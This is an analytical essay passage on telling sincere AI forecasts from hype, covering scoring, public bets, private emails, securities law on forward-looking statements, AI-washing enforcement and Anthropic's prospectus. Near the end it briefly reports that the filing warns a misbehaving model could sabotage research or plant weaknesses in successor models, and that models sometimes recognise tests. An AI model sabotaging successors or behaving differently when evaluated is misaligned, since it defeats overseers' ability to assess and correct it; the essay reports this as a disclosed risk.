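The outcome of a single forecast is weak evidence of whether the forecaster exaggerated. Suppose two forecasters both believe the office-work event has a 30% chance, but one says 30% and the other says 90%. If the event happens, the first gets a squared-error penalty of 0.49 and the second gets 0.01. If 30% was the right probability, the exaggerator will look better 30% of the time.

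Several forecasts are better than one, but ten are still too few to judge a forecaster reliably. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events. There is a 15% chance that five or fewer will happen. If another forecaster also says 70% for ten unrelated events, but each has only a 50% chance of happening, there is a 17% chance that seven or more will happen and hide his overconfidence.

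Statisticians often accept a test that wrongly flags a sound forecaster 5% of the time and correctly flags a bad one 80% of the time. Telling these two forecasters apart that reliably takes about 35 independent forecasts. A company head who makes three clear five-year forecasts a year would need almost twelve years to make that many, and the last ones would come due five years later. Forecasts about AI also aren't independent, because one good model can determine the outcome of several at once, as happened with the test scores in the 2022 tournament.

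Listeners can't tell whether a forecast is hype when it is made if they have only a number to go on. Usually they can also consider the reasons forecasters give, what they say to other people and how they spend their own money.

Science Media Centre Spain's *How to spot hype in a scientific field*, a checklist for journalists, suggests comparing a field's promises with its results, finding out who gains, and asking independent experts. It adds that a financial interest doesn't make research less valuable. This is sensible advice about a whole field, but to judge a particular forecast, a journalist needs to look at how the forecaster made it. The checklist also repeats the rule that anything that seems too good to be true probably is. A journalist who followed that rule in 2022 would have dismissed a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

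### An event, a date and a probability

A forecast that names a definite event and date can be proved wrong, so people who only want to impress tend to avoid making one. The Spanish checklist quotes Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that technology would provide tools to combat poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. He was discussing nanotechnology and gave no date in that passage, so the forecast could never be proved wrong.

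Making a forecast definite takes some work. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, with three others, agreed a bet on whether AI would bring explosive growth, which they defined as a rise of at least 15% in a year in American output per person, after inflation, by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of human beings.

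A promoter can meet the standard of naming a specific outcome and a date by predicting something easy, such as that AI will pass another professional exam by 2030, and letting the audience imagine larger advances. He can also choose a date so distant that nobody will hold him to it. Some honest people fail to meet the standard, such as a doctor who warns a patient that his drinking will eventually make him ill. She may be right, though she can't say which organ will fail first or when.

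A stated probability exposes false certainty and lets readers score the forecast later. *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, a forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, which is much more informative than "AGI could be here by 2027".

But a number is easy to give, and the promoter in the table gave one. A fairly low probability of something spectacular is particularly safe. Someone who says there is a 20% chance of AGI next year gets a headline, and if nothing happens he can say he thought it unlikely.

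Refusing to give a number can be honest rather than evasive. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that ordinary scoring rules assume a forecaster's belief fits a single probability distribution. Some beliefs are too imprecise for that. If a researcher can honestly say only that the chance is between 10% and 40%, picking 25% to satisfy an interviewer would overstate what she knows.

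### Reasons, and what would change the forecaster's mind

If a forecaster publishes her reasoning, readers can check it without having to trust her, and they will notice if her number has no support. But a promoter can publish a long report full of charts, all selected to support one conclusion. Readers can catch some of this by changing one assumption, such as the rate at which computing power grows, and seeing whether the predicted date changes. If the date stays the same whatever the assumptions, the forecaster probably chose it before doing the analysis.

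Honest people sometimes give no reasons for their forecasts. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought that a widely read post about the imminent danger of AI had strongly overstated its case, and they offered to bet against it. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* gave their terms but no argument, and some readers called this misleading. Barnett replied that people would make fewer bets if every bet had to come with an essay. His reply was reasonable, since writing out a view on AGI can take many hours, and someone who bets on a vague hunch still loses money if it is wrong.

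Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven events that would count against them and bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. The list included an Olympiad gold medal, a score above 90% on the MATH test, a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any. Naming such conditions in advance makes it harder to explain away evidence against a forecast. Barnett said in November 2022 that he would probably lose and conceded the following March. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, two years before the deadline.

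A promoter could promise to reconsider only under conditions that will never arise, such as AI making no progress at all before 2035. Honest forecasters can also choose the wrong conditions. In a retrospective, Barnett wrote that the bet had been a bad one even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time. One of the seven events was a score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU test, where guessing earns 25%, and he came to think that such a score wouldn't show great competence. A reader made the opposite complaint about the robot, saying that an AGI might rule every country and still be unable to wash dishes. If a milestone turns out to mean less than the forecaster thought, she may be right not to change her mind, although she will look stubborn.

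### What the forecaster tells other people

A forecaster who believes her number should give the same one to investors, regulators and journalists. Stock analysts can gain by telling different audiences different things. In *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024) describe analysts who often issue overly optimistic public recommendations to generate trades from small investors, while privately giving useful information to a few fund managers. Outsiders can check AI companies for similar differences by comparing interviews with documents written for investors, such as Anthropic's prospectus.

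Comparing what a researcher tells different audiences exposes only careless promoters, because a careful one will give everyone the same inflated figure. It can also make an honest researcher look dishonest. If her project depends on new funding, she might honestly give a higher chance of success to a sponsor who is about to provide it than to a journalist. Small changes in a question's wording can also affect the answer, as they did in Grace's survey of AI researchers. Before accusing anyone, a listener should check that both audiences asked the same question.

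Private statements are better evidence, because people have less reason to perform for an audience. Lawsuits occasionally make them public. *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003), an announcement by the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes an unusually clear case from the dot-com boom. On the day Merrill Lynch began publishing research on GoTo.com, a client emailed the bank's analyst Henry Blodget to ask what was interesting about the company except banking fees. Blodget answered "nothin". He also privately called InfoSpace's stock a "powder keg". The bank's reports on the two companies left out these views. Merrill Lynch and Blodget settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

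Another email in the case is weaker evidence. In September 2000 the bank gave a favourable rating to Internet Capital Group, and two weeks later Blodget wrote privately that it had been "a disaster". In a falling market an honest analyst might change his mind in two weeks. (He would then owe the public an update.)

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". The private message came out in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a reader's compilation. It suggests that Altman took the prospect of advanced AI seriously before he had an AI company to promote. But he went on to say that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and Musk became OpenAI's main funder,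 so the message may also have been a sales pitch.

Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked in his private notes in September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This is good evidence that he had a financial stake, but it is no evidence of exaggeration, since someone who wants to get rich can still describe his technology accurately. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in the trial over Musk's claims, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed them. But the trial was about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether anyone misreported a forecast.

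Private messages can mislead about whether someone believes their public forecasts. A promoter who knows that a court may read his messages can make the same claims in private as in public. Honest people vent, joke and think aloud in private, and one gloomy email after a bad week isn't a considered forecast. Researchers can sometimes learn more by asking people directly. Science Media Centre Spain cites an article in which quantum physicists acknowledged that they had helped to create hype to secure funding, and blamed the academic system.

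### Bets

A bet adds a penalty for being wrong. In the earlier illustration, the reward for optimism moved the forecaster's report from 30% to 50%. If the penalty were ten times as large, the same reward would move her report only to 32%. A bet has this effect only if the stake is large compared with what the forecaster gains from being believed. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk to a $500,000 bet over his views on AGI. To someone with $200 billion, that stake matters about as much as 25 cents does to someone with $100,000.

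The odds of a bet give only a rough idea of what each bettor believes. MacAskill stakes $10,000 to win $40,000 (for charity), so he breaks even if explosive growth has a 20% chance. If both men care only about the money, MacAskill must think the chance is at least 20% and Moll must think it is at most 20%, but MacAskill could believe it is 25% or 70%. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives both bettors' beliefs. The odds implied about a 17% chance of a crash, while the man betting on one believed the chance was about 25% and his opponent about 4%.

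Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a more lopsided bet at the end of 2024, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks included following the plot of a new film and making a Nobel-quality discovery with little human help. If AI succeeds, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if it fails, Brundage donates $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs AI to have about a 91% chance of success to break even on average. Marcus could expect to come out ahead even if he thought AI had a 90% chance, so *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, which made Brundage's terms very generous.

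A footnote to the bet makes that weaker evidence of strong conviction than it appears. Both men promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, and the winner only gets to choose the charity. If Brundage loses, he gives up that choice and some reputation, but no more money than if he had won. The growth bet has a weakness too, because nobody put money aside in advance and the parties trust each other to pay. Still, Andrew Ho, who is betting against explosive growth, is risking $200,000 to win $50,000, and few people would do that for show.

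A company head could treat a lost bet as cheap advertising. He could also build a good record by betting large sums on near-certainties, and *Foresight Arena* gives this as a reason to grade forecasters by Brier score instead of profit.

Refusing a bet is poor evidence of insincerity, because the terms often don't match the forecaster's belief. A forecast on Astral Codex Ten gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027. As one reader summarised it, it also gave a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI. The reader said that if the author meant this, he should bet at three to one that employment would start to collapse in 2027 or 2028. Even with the odds in his favour, he would need a 25% chance of winning to break even. If the other scenarios were slower, his own figures gave only a 12.5% chance of AGI by 2027 followed by such a rapid takeover of jobs. The losses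 also needn't be spread evenly over the ten years, so they might not start by 2028, and a sincere forecaster should have turned the bet down.

Barnett and Besiroglu faced a similar objection. They also offered a version of their bet to 2030, with the other side risking $3,000 to win $1,000. A reader pointed out that the post they were attacking had claimed only a more than 30% chance of AGI, while their bet made sense only to somebody more than 75% sure of winning. Barnett answered that the seven events fell far short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should think them much more likely. Another reader noted that a one-third return over nearly eight years, less than 4% a year, was worse than he would expect from an index fund.

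Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if he wins. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could end humanity, got round this by having Caplan pay at once. If the world survives until 2030, Yudkowsky repays the money plus Caplan's winnings. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* records a similar bet, for €10,000, on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. But declining such an offer doesn't make someone a fraud, because a person who expects the world to end and wants money now might get better terms from a bank.

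### Costly conduct

People also show what they believe by what they give up. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit and could not pay him a return. This is fair evidence that he thought AI would matter, but hardly any evidence of when he expected AGI, because the gift would have made as much sense whether he expected it in 2025 or 2060.

A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would not have made it. Anthropic gave up sales when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, but an insincere company would have done the same if the publicity was worth more than the sales. Outsiders would need to estimate the value of the publicity and the lost sales before treating the decision as strong evidence of sincerity.

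A founder who puts her savings into an AI company shows that she believes in it, but she also gains a reason to exaggerate. A sacrifice is the clearest evidence of sincerity when it leaves the person with nothing to gain, such as resigning and giving up the shares. Many honest people can't afford to do that, so an engineer with a mortgage and a sick child may stay in her job even if she believes every word of a warning.

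Like private messages, sacrifices show whether a person is lying, but not whether their belief is reasonable. People have given up careers and fortunes for baseless forecasts.

### Revision after error

A forecaster who cares about the truth will usually respond to a missed forecast by predicting a longer wait or admitting more doubt. One who wants attention can keep making the same promise with a new date, saying "next year" every year. Musk said in 2015 that self-driving was almost a solved problem, and as Thais recounts, he went on promoting Tesla's abilities while repeatedly having to walk back or qualify his claims.

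Experts on the LEAP panel revised their forecasts in a more ordinary way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes are small, as one would expect if the respondents had weighed nine months of news against what they already believed.

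Promoters can revise their forecasts too, and publicly admitting an error can help them introduce the next bold claim. Explaining what went wrong matters more than revising, and Barnett did this when he went through his milestones one by one. Sometimes no revision is needed, for instance when an event the forecaster gave a 25% chance doesn't happen.

### Two public forecasts

In 2024 Musk, who ran xAI, said his guess was that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus quotes him in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. The forecast has a date and two hedges, "my guess" and "probably", which is more than many forecasts have. But "smarter" is vague. Pocket calculators were already better than any human at long division, and no machine in 2025 was better than a good plumber at fixing a leak, so whether the forecast came true depends on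 which tasks count.

Musk justified his forecast by saying that the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing about tenfold every six to nine months, and that software was improving too. A listener could check the growth in hardware, but Musk didn't explain how that growth would produce an AI smarter than any person, or say what would change his mind. Marcus publicly disagreed, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million, though the parties would first have had to agree on what "smarter" meant. Musk's record on self-driving cars was another reason to distrust his dates.

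The reasons Musk gave did not justify saying "probably", so a listener in 2024 could fairly have called the forecast exaggerated. She could not have known whether he believed it. His stake in xAI gave him a motive to exaggerate, but his donations to OpenAI suggest that he had taken AI seriously for years.

The LEAP panel's spring 2026 forecast is far more exact. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

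Multiplying these medians gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast, since the panel thought AGI was somewhat more likely than not to take longer.

This forecast specifies an event, dates and probabilities, and the institute publishes an analysis of the panellists' reasons. The panellists have little to gain by inflating a group median, but they stake no money of their own, outsiders can't check their private messages, and nobody can score the later dates for decades. The numbers are probably sincere, but sincere and precise numbers can still be inaccurate, and the same panel had recently underestimated progress on difficult programming problems. A student who starts a forty-year career in 2026 can still use the forecast. It implies a roughly 60% chance that such a system will exist before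 she retires, and she might reasonably raise that a little because of the panel's recent underestimate.

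## How does the law tell a forecast from a misleading promise?

An investor who buys shares because of a bad forecast can sometimes recover her losses from the forecaster, although a student who picks the wrong career because of one can't. American judges therefore have long experience separating forecasts that turned out wrong from those that misled people.

Investors who think a company misled them usually sue in one of two ways. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue for their losses if that document contains an important falsehood or leaves out something readers needed to avoid being misled. SEC Actions' *Omnicare*, a post on a securities law blog, points out that they don't have to prove anyone meant to deceive them. For remarks made elsewhere, such as in interviews,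 investors usually rely on Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud, and have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

### Praise that no sensible buyer relies on

Puffery is praise so vague that no reasonable buyer or investor would rely on it. In 1918 the American judge Learned Hand wrote a well-known opinion on it in *Vulcan Metals v. Simmons*. Vulcan had bought the patents and equipment for a vacuum cleaner after hearing extravagant praise of it. Hand wrote that there are "some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously", and he refused to treat the general praise as fraud. But Vulcan also complained that the sellers had falsely claimed they had never tried to market the machine. Hand thought a jury should hear that complaint, because the claim concerned a plain fact about the past.

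Much of what AI companies say about the future would probably count as puffery because it is too vague to be proved false. For example, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that its AI could "transform every sector of the global economy", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*.

The puffery doctrine gives forecasters a reason to avoid numbers. A company head who says that AI will change everything runs little legal risk, while one who says that it will write 90% of the code within six months gives investors a specific claim to sue over. Yet the second statement is more useful, because people can check it. Unlike the doctrine, a scoring rule such as Brier's rewards forecasters for giving honest probabilities.

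### The safe harbour of 1995

Congress noticed that companies might stop making forecasts if every missed one led to a lawsuit. In 1995 it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which includes a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for future products. The safe harbour protects companies from private lawsuits, but not from prosecutors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator.

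A company can qualify in either of two main ways. It can label the statement as forward-looking and add meaningful cautions about the important factors that could make events turn out differently. Without such cautions, it is still protected unless the investors prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading, and proving recklessness isn't enough.

Suppose a listed AI company forecasts that its revenue will triple next year, and warns that its largest customer is testing a rival's product. If the customer leaves, revenue falls and investors sue, the warning should protect the company. If the company had warned only that "results may differ", a court would probably find the warning meaningless, and the investors would have to prove that an executive knew the forecast was false.

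The word "or" in the statute has troubled judges because it seems to let a company make a forecast it knows to be false if it adds good cautions. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant once the cautions are adequate. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), another appeals court was more demanding about the cautions. It let a suit against a medical company proceed because the court couldn't yet tell whether the company had disclosed the risks it privately considered most important.

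The safe harbour covers only companies that file regular public reports, so a private AI start-up can't use it. The statute's text on govinfo, the US government's document service, also excludes any forward-looking statement "made in connection with an initial public offering", a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors know least about a company at that point, and its owners stand to gain a lot from optimism. A similar provision on govinfo, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, covers suits under the other main securities statute, which includes the ban on fraud.

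### Warnings that match the forecast

Companies not covered by the safe harbour may be able to use an older rule made by judges, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. If a document surrounds a forecast with specific enough warnings, a court may decide that no reasonable investor would have relied on the forecast alone. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that both private and public companies can use the doctrine. Courts apply different standards, but the doctrine generally protects only speakers who did not intend to deceive.

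A leading case concerned Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus for $675 million of bonds said that the owners believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It didn't, and bondholders sued. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against them, because the prospectus had warned at length that the casino had no operating history and might not earn enough to cover the interest. The court added that warnings must be "substantive and tailored" to the forecast in question, so a standard paragraph about uncertainty would not have protected the owners.

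By that standard, a warning about its customers might protect an AI company's sales forecast, but a warning about human extinction would not. Anthropic told investors that many of its customers had no long-term contracts and could stop spending "at any time and for any reason", as Michael Hiltzik notes in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

A warning also fails if the danger it describes has already arrived. In 1996 a New York judge compared this to a hiker who warns his companion about a ditch when he knows that the Grand Canyon is one foot away. In 2023 another appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for saying that personal data might be misused when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. An AI company that says its agents "could" break into other firms' systems therefore needs to mention any time they have. Hindustan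 Times reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in its filing.

### When an opinion misleads

Most forecasts are opinions, and the main authority on misleading opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. A lower court held that the funds only needed to show that the opinion was wrong, but the Supreme Court disagreed. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2015), the Court said an opinion can be an untrue statement in two ways: the speaker doesn't sincerely hold it, or it contains a false statement of fact.

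Justice Elena Kagan used the example of a television maker to show how a statement of opinion can contain a false fact. The company's chief executive says he believes his sets have the highest resolution on the market because they use a patented technology that competitors can't get. If competitors can get it, he has made a false statement, even if his opinion of the sets is sincere.

An opinion can also mislead through what it leaves out. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that a company can be liable for omitting important facts about how it reached an opinion if those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the opinion to imply. Someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a formal filing will assume that the company asked a lawyer. But companies needn't report every doubt. In Kagan's example,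 an investor has no complaint if a company doesn't mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues.

The table applies these rules to an invented sentence in a registration statement: "We believe our system will do most office work within five years."

| What investors later discover | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Five years pass and the system does little office work | No liability for being wrong |
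| The executives who approved the sentence privately expected it to take twenty years | Liability, because they did not hold the opinion |
| The sentence continued "because it already does half of ours", and the true share was a tenth | Liability for the false fact |
| Nobody had studied the question, or the only internal study pointed to fifteen years | Possible liability for the omission |
| One analyst out of seven had doubts | Probably no liability |

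The rule on omissions comes closest to a legal test for hype, because it requires a court to consider whether the speaker's evidence was as good as the statement implied. Speakers can be liable under it even if they believe what they say. But the investors have to name particular facts that the company left out, which Kagan called "no small task". A company can also avoid liability by admitting that its forecast is a guess.

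### Tesla's self-driving promises

In 2023 Tesla shareholders sued the company and Elon Musk for fraud over several years of statements about its driver-assistance software, including statements about how safe it was and Musk's forecasts, with deadlines, of when the cars would drive themselves. In September 2024 Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the complaint but let the shareholders rewrite it. She found that the law protected some of the statements as forecasts or plans, and that the shareholders had not adequately shown that the others were false or that the defendants meant to deceive anyone.

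The ruling doesn't mean that Musk's forecasts were reasonable, because a fraud suit requires evidence of what he knew when he made them. Someone who says "next year" five times may be lying by the fifth, or may be sincerely wrong every time. To show which, shareholders need evidence like Henry Blodget's emails, and they usually have to describe it in their complaint before they can demand the company's documents.

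### "AI washing" and Nate

Regulators have had more success with claims about existing products. In March 2024 the SEC announced its first settlements over "AI washing", or exaggerating a business's use of AI. Delphia, an investment firm, had said it used its clients' data to make its AI smarter so it could spot companies "about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

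Delphia told clients in its slogan that its AI would pick future winners, which was a forecast. But the SEC only had to find out whether the firm was using its clients' data as it had said, so it didn't need to wait to see how Delphia's investments performed.

In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help.

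Prosecutors brought a more serious case that April against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a shopping app. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping site. According to the indictment, the share of purchases it completed automatically was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. Prosecutors would still have to prove this at trial. If the allegations are true, the case doesn't depend on Saniger's forecasts about shopping, because the app couldn't do what he said it already did.

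In all these cases, somebody could check the claim against records that already existed, such as a log of who placed each order, but there are no records yet of the office work that AI will do in 2031.

### Anthropic addresses its investors

One way to look for exaggeration is to compare what a forecaster tells different audiences, and Anthropic has provided an unusually good opportunity to do this. For years its leaders had warned the public that AI might end humanity. On 26 October 2026 it published a prospectus, the part of the registration statement meant for investors, in which a false statement could cost it a great deal of money. In September, Semafor had wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the company's lawyers would word such a risk.

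According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise them, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. In another passage, which Hiltzik quotes, the company said that such systems "could" pose these risks "to society" if people didn't develop and deploy them responsibly. It added that it could give no assurance that its efforts to reduce the risks would succeed.

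Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the company's risk disclosures "perhaps the wildest" ever seen from a company going public. They fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages (28%), whereas those of SpaceX, which went public in June, fill 38 of more than 250.

The length of a company's risk section is weak evidence of what the company believes. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. The 1995 safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, so specific warnings are the best legal protection a company has for its forecasts.

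Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and has followed Anthropic closely, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the reporters. He thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot". It mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, he wrote, and treated the problem of keeping AI to its intended aims as mostly routine, because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. (The sentences quoted above are grammatically active, but they do describe "AI systems" as posing the risk and don't mention who is building them.)

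Both readings can be right, because Anthropic's prospectus is extreme compared with other companies' prospectuses but mild compared with its own leaders' public statements. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The warnings that reporters quoted from the prospectus include no probabilities or dates.

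Anthropic may have softened its language to avoid frightening buyers. But a prospectus is meant to help people decide whether to buy shares, and a probability of extinction is of limited use for that. Mowshowitz himself jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Risk factors also describe harm to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers shareholders' potential losses from AI but not the harm it could do to everyone else.

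### Self-improving AI in the prospectus

The prospectus is closer to Anthropic's other statements when it discusses AI that helps build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. Nolan reports that the prospectus tells investors that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warns that a badly behaved model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models, and that progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard its models.

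Mowshowitz reads self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. He also notes that although Anthropic calls for restraint and will let outside evaluators work inside the company, it won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

These statements carry different legal risks. The claim that the models' share of the code is growing is factual, and a court could order the company to produce the figures. The claim that rivals will win otherwise is an opinion, so *Omnicare* applies, and investors could ask what analysis it was based on. Anthropic also gave the White House a date for Nobel-level AI. If it had put that date in a registration statement, investors could have asked whether its executives believed it and whether its own research pointed to a later one.

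### What the warnings prove about sincerity

Anthropic's leaders warned the public about extinction, and the company's prospectus included that risk too. Leaving it out would have made them look insincere, so including it is some evidence that they meant the warning.

That test was easy to pass, however, because a company can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a serious risk but almost never for including a far-fetched one. After years of public warnings, Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the prospectus to mention extinction whether or not anyone at the company still believed in it, since a shareholder could have quoted Amodei's own words in court. The company knows this, as Chakravorti points out that it warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". So the warning about extinction is only weak evidence of sincerity, and it doesn't settle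 whether talk of danger also helps to sell the product.

Some of the narrower admissions are more informative, because a company that only wanted to look powerful would have had less reason to make them. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft that Reuters saw in September, in which Anthropic said that its models sometimes realise they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission describes a weakness in Anthropic's own methods and might well put off a customer who cares about safety.

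### Exaggeration beyond the law's reach

The law has offered little protection against excessive warnings since at least 1975, when the Supreme Court decided *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores*. Blue Chip sold stamps that shops gave to their customers as rewards. To settle a competition case, it had to offer shares cheaply to shops that had used the stamps. One of them, Manor, claimed that Blue Chip had written a gloomy prospectus to put the shops off, so that it could later sell the shares to the public at a higher price. The Court didn't decide whether this was true. It held that only people who had bought or sold shares could sue under the fraud rule, so Manor, which said the prospectus had deterred it from buying, could not.

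An investor who avoids an AI company because its chief executive exaggerates the danger is in Manor's position. The student is too, whichever way the forecast misled her, because she never traded any shares. Securities law also rarely applies to an academic who inflates a forecast in a newspaper, or a charity that does so to attract donors, though other laws may apply if they lie to get money.

Investors also have limited time to sue over a misleading forecast. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If the price falls to $50 and the prospectus proves misleading, people who bought in the offering could claim up to $33 a share under Section 11, minus any part of the fall the company can show had other causes. They would have to sue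 within three years of the offering, by November 2029, when nobody will know whether a forecast for 2035 was right. They would therefore need evidence of what the company believed or left out in 2026.

Sincere overconfidence is the hardest kind of exaggeration to challenge under the law. If Herbert Simon had put his 1957 chess prediction in a registration statement, investors who lost money would probably have had no case under *Omnicare*, because he believed the prediction and told his audience which programs he based it on.

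## Are warnings that AI is dangerous a sales pitch?

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares in November. This would not have surprised the many critics who think talk of extinction helps AI companies sell themselves. They made that accusation most loudly in September, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote online that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He expected the accusation, and Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as saying "This is not a marketing stunt."

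### Criti-hype

Critics of these warnings often call them "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic does this by accepting a company's boast and presenting it as a threat. For example, if a company claims that its adverts can control what people buy, a critic who warns that this power is dangerous is also telling advertisers that the adverts work.

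The US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion recognition software to spot dissidents in public places with great accuracy. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their sellers claim, argues that such a warning supports the makers' claim that the software can read emotions, which may help them sell it where the law doesn't protect people. The warning also draws attention away from the harm that faulty software does, such as getting an innocent person questioned because a camera misread his face.

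Merkley had no software to sell. Vinsel's term "criti-hype" covers outside critics who believe too much of what companies tell them, and it doesn't require a motive. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) uses it in much the same way, for critics who inflate a technology's dangers. But in 2026 many writers applied the word to people inside the companies. Ioan Marc Jones, writing for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. Used this way, the word is a charge of self-interest rather than gullibility, and supporting it requires different evidence.

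Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype, in either sense of the word, assumes that the warning is exaggerated. A critic who says this of Coxon's warning therefore has to show that AI is less dangerous than Coxon thinks. Richard Seymour tries to show this in *Jacobin*. He argues that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat does, and that people who tell stories about AI plotting against humans mistake a description of its behaviour for a cause.

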